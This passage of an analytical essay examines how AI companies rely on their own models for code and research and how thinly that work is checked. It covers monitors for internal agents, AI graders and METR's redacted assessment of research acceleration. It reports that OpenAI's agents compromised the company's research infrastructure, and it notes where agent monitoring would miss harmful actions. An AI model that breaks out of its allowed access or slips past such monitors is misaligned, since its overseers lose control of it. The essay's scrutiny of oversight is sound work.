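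A count of cases that leaves out those lawyers is a poor measure of how risky it is to skip the check. Suppose 1,000 lawyers file unchecked briefs, 5% of the briefs contain an invented case, and courts notice 40% of those. The list grows by 20. If only 100 lawyers file unchecked briefs but half of the briefs contain an invented case, and courts notice the same share, the list also grows by 20, even though skipping the check is ten times as risky.

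Some fields also have many more people looking for mistakes. An opposing lawyer is paid to read the other side's brief, and a judge can look up a citation in minutes. An internal business plan has no such readers, and an army keeps its target lists secret. Legal cases may therefore dominate the public record even if lawyers are no more careless than managers or officers.

The explanations should also be treated with caution. A lawyer facing a fine has reason to plead haste or ignorance, and a firm that wants to keep a client has reason to describe a lapse as a departure from its usual procedures. A court could learn more by sampling filings at random, looking up every citation and asking the lawyers what they had checked before filing. The sample would also include correct citations that the lawyers had not checked.

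## AI companies' reports on relying on their own models

Companies that build AI systems have strong rivals, use the most capable models before their customers can, and know better than most people how those models fail. An AI company that skips a check very likely knows the risk, whereas a lawyer who files invented citations may not have known that chatbots make them up. The company's habits are therefore better evidence of whether it thinks checking is worth the time. Most of what the public knows about those habits comes from the companies themselves.

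### Who reads the code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure measures the quantity of code and almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

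Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to work out what the eightfold rise means for research. He concludes that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. He also discloses that Claude checked his mathematics but no other human did.

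Before anyone can merge a proposed code change at Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now checks it for bugs and security flaws. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the chatbot's website. Those bugs had passed any checks Anthropic used at the time, so the reviewer can evidently catch bugs that they missed.

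The test does not show how well the AI reviewer would do in place of human reviewers. Bugs that human reviewers stopped never caused an incident, so they were not in the sample. Anthropic also attributes the faulty code to its engineers, which suggests that Claude was mostly checking human work. The AI reviewer now mostly checks code that Claude wrote, and may miss the same mistakes that Claude missed when writing it.

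Anthropic gives no figure for how many changes a person also reads, but it reports that human review has become a bottleneck. It explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Skipping review therefore becomes more tempting as AI speeds up the writing, because it raises output by a larger proportion. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. Skipping the review raises output by 25%, because each change takes eight hours instead of ten. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, skipping the review triples output, because each change takes one hour instead of three.

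The temptation to skip review exists even without a rival or a target like the one at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines of code they produce. But a rival would gain much more from skipping review now than it would have before AI.

An example from Anthropic shows how little attention a person may be able to give each change an AI makes. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Spending ten minutes reviewing each fix would have taken that engineer about 133 hours, or most of a working month. The fall in errors, which could be measured without reading every fix, is good evidence that the fixes worked but weaker evidence that they broke nothing else.

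### Research that agents carry out

Mistakes in research can be harder to spot than mistakes in code, because an experiment with a subtle flaw still produces a result. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes an index, published by Anthropic in September 2026, of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, ranging from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

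Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above on a scale that grades how much of the work the AI does, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. A supervisor at AL4 might rerun the analysis or only glance at a summary, so the increase doesn't show how much of the work went unverified.

Anthropic also reported how it monitors its agents, about 30,000 of which were running at any given time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews actions afterwards. Each week the monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further review and sends about 50 of them to people, or one in 2,000.

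This channel therefore shows people very little of what the agents do, although researchers also see the results of their own agents' work. Reading only 50 transcripts is reasonable if the system reliably picks out the worst ones. The block rate is not enough to establish that, because it leaves out harmful actions that the monitor missed. Having people read a random sample of transcripts that raised no alarm would be a better check. Even a perfect monitor for dangerous actions would probably miss an agent that drew the wrong conclusion from a harmless experiment.

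In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of their own. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

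Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In those cases, people were watching the agents closely enough to correct them. In the rest, the agent succeeded without help, though someone may still have checked the result. The figure covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, so it leaves out the tasks that are hardest to judge, where people are also most likely to accept a wrong answer.

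OpenAI also found that researchers were asking colleagues for less technical help. Posts in one of its main support channels fell, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. This saves time but removes an informal check, since a colleague who helps with a broken experiment may notice that the experiment itself is a bad idea.

### When the model marks its own work

Some of the evidence that AI models have become reliable enough to need less checking is produced by AI models. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model graded the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections.

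Anthropic also cites a steady fall in how often its staff correct Claude or take over from it. Both measures improve when Claude makes fewer mistakes, but they can also improve when people notice fewer mistakes, for example because they have stopped reading the code. Hila described the same problem for individual users.

Anthropic used a better design to test Claude's research judgment. It took 129 real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction, and showed its models only what had happened before the wrong turn. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggested next step with the researcher's. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64%.

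In these moments, the person had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, where the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher cannot know in advance which kind of moment she is in. At these rates, she would need to be about to choose badly in at least 68% of cases for always taking the model's suggestion to beat her own choice more than half the time. The test suggests that Claude is useful as a second opinion, but it does not support following its advice by default.

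Claude does best when a machine can score the result. In one exercise, agents had to find out how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which became clear only when someone tried it on them. A score fixed in advance lets a company check thousands of attempts with almost no effort, but the check is only as good as the score's match to what the company wants. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so they kept the part of the work that most needed human judgment.

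### What outsiders could verify

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that they will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. These reports draw partly on staff surveys about how much the models help. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

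Staff estimates have since risen. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. By October, staff using the most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally.

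METR had unusual access from August to October to data on unreleased models, and its own estimate was much lower. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Amdahl's law can reconcile the two numbers. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by

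1/((1 − f) + f/s).

If half the work becomes 12 times faster and the other half does not change, the whole speeds up by only 1.8 times. The staff could therefore be right about their own tasks even if the company's progress has only doubled. METR's measure may exaggerate the real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to verify.

METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the speed-up from AI, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. For example, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2 in the public version, while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

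That difference matters because Anthropic has committed to watching for a threshold of dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it, in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company that decides for itself whether it has crossed such a threshold has a commercial reason to read an uncertain estimate favourably, though this does not prove that Anthropic did.

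Readers cannot check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Competition was therefore one reason readers have to take the result on trust, though it had no visible effect on METR's own checking.

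### Can rivals slow down?

METR's figures give a rough idea of what an AI company would lose by refusing its own models' help. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, a company without that help would work at 1.2 times the old pace instead of double. It would make as much progress in a year as used to take about 14 months, while a rival that used AI would make as much as used to take 24.

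Few people propose giving up AI entirely, and more careful checking would take away only part of the gain. If it took away a quarter, the company would work at 1.8 times the old pace, or 10% slower than a rival that did not check as carefully. That loss is modest where several companies can share a market, but it could be decisive in a race like the ones modelled earlier, where a tiny lead wins everything. The choice depends most on how much of the gain careful checking would take away, which is unknown.

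Anthropic gives competition as a reason not to pause alone. *When AI builds itself* argues that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve much less than a joint pause. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made this appeal. Investors might welcome a pause that binds every developer, but they would have more reason to object if it bound only Anthropic.

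Support for a joint slowdown grew during the year. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow the improvement of its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

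A company that endorses a joint slowdown doesn't have to change anything until the others agree to one. It would be unfair to treat METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace as proof that Amodei did not mean his appeal, because METR stopped gathering evidence on 29 October, less than seven weeks after his essay, and Anthropic had finished training some of the models behind the estimate by then. The finding does show how fast the company was moving when he made the appeal.

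OpenAI's behaviour in the summer is stronger evidence, because it stopped some work without waiting for anyone else. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Meanwhile, it tightened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

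OpenAI's pause counts against the idea that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. But OpenAI paused only part of its work, and it had its own reasons to do so, because the failure had happened inside the company and a repetition would have damaged it directly. In the terms of the earlier models, the loss L fell on the firm making the decision. The pause is weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for a danger that fell mainly on other people.

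A restriction on one system can easily shift work to another. On 7 August, OpenAI confined a model called Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI assigned to this class of models in the training it analysed fell by 59.2%. The amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

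Those percentages imply that the other models were already using nearly three times as much computing power as the Astra class. If Astra-class work had used 100 units and the rest 293, the total would have fallen from 393 to about 384, roughly 2%. The restriction still served its purpose if Astra was the dangerous model. But a rule that slows work on one system will not slow a company much while it has others to use. Similarly, a rule requiring people to verify one AI system's advice could have little effect if they can switch to a system the rule does not cover.

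A lasting slowdown would require companies to be able to check that their rivals were keeping to it. Anthropic notes that companies can hide training runs far more easily than a country can hide missile silos, and that whoever continued in secret might take the lead. Outside evaluators could help, but their measurements may be imprecise. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only estimate that the pace of progress was between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate. An estimate that wide could miss a company breaking a promise to slow from 2 times the old rate to 1.5. An agreement to stop particular training runs or cap a company's computing power would be easier to monitor than one to slow progress.
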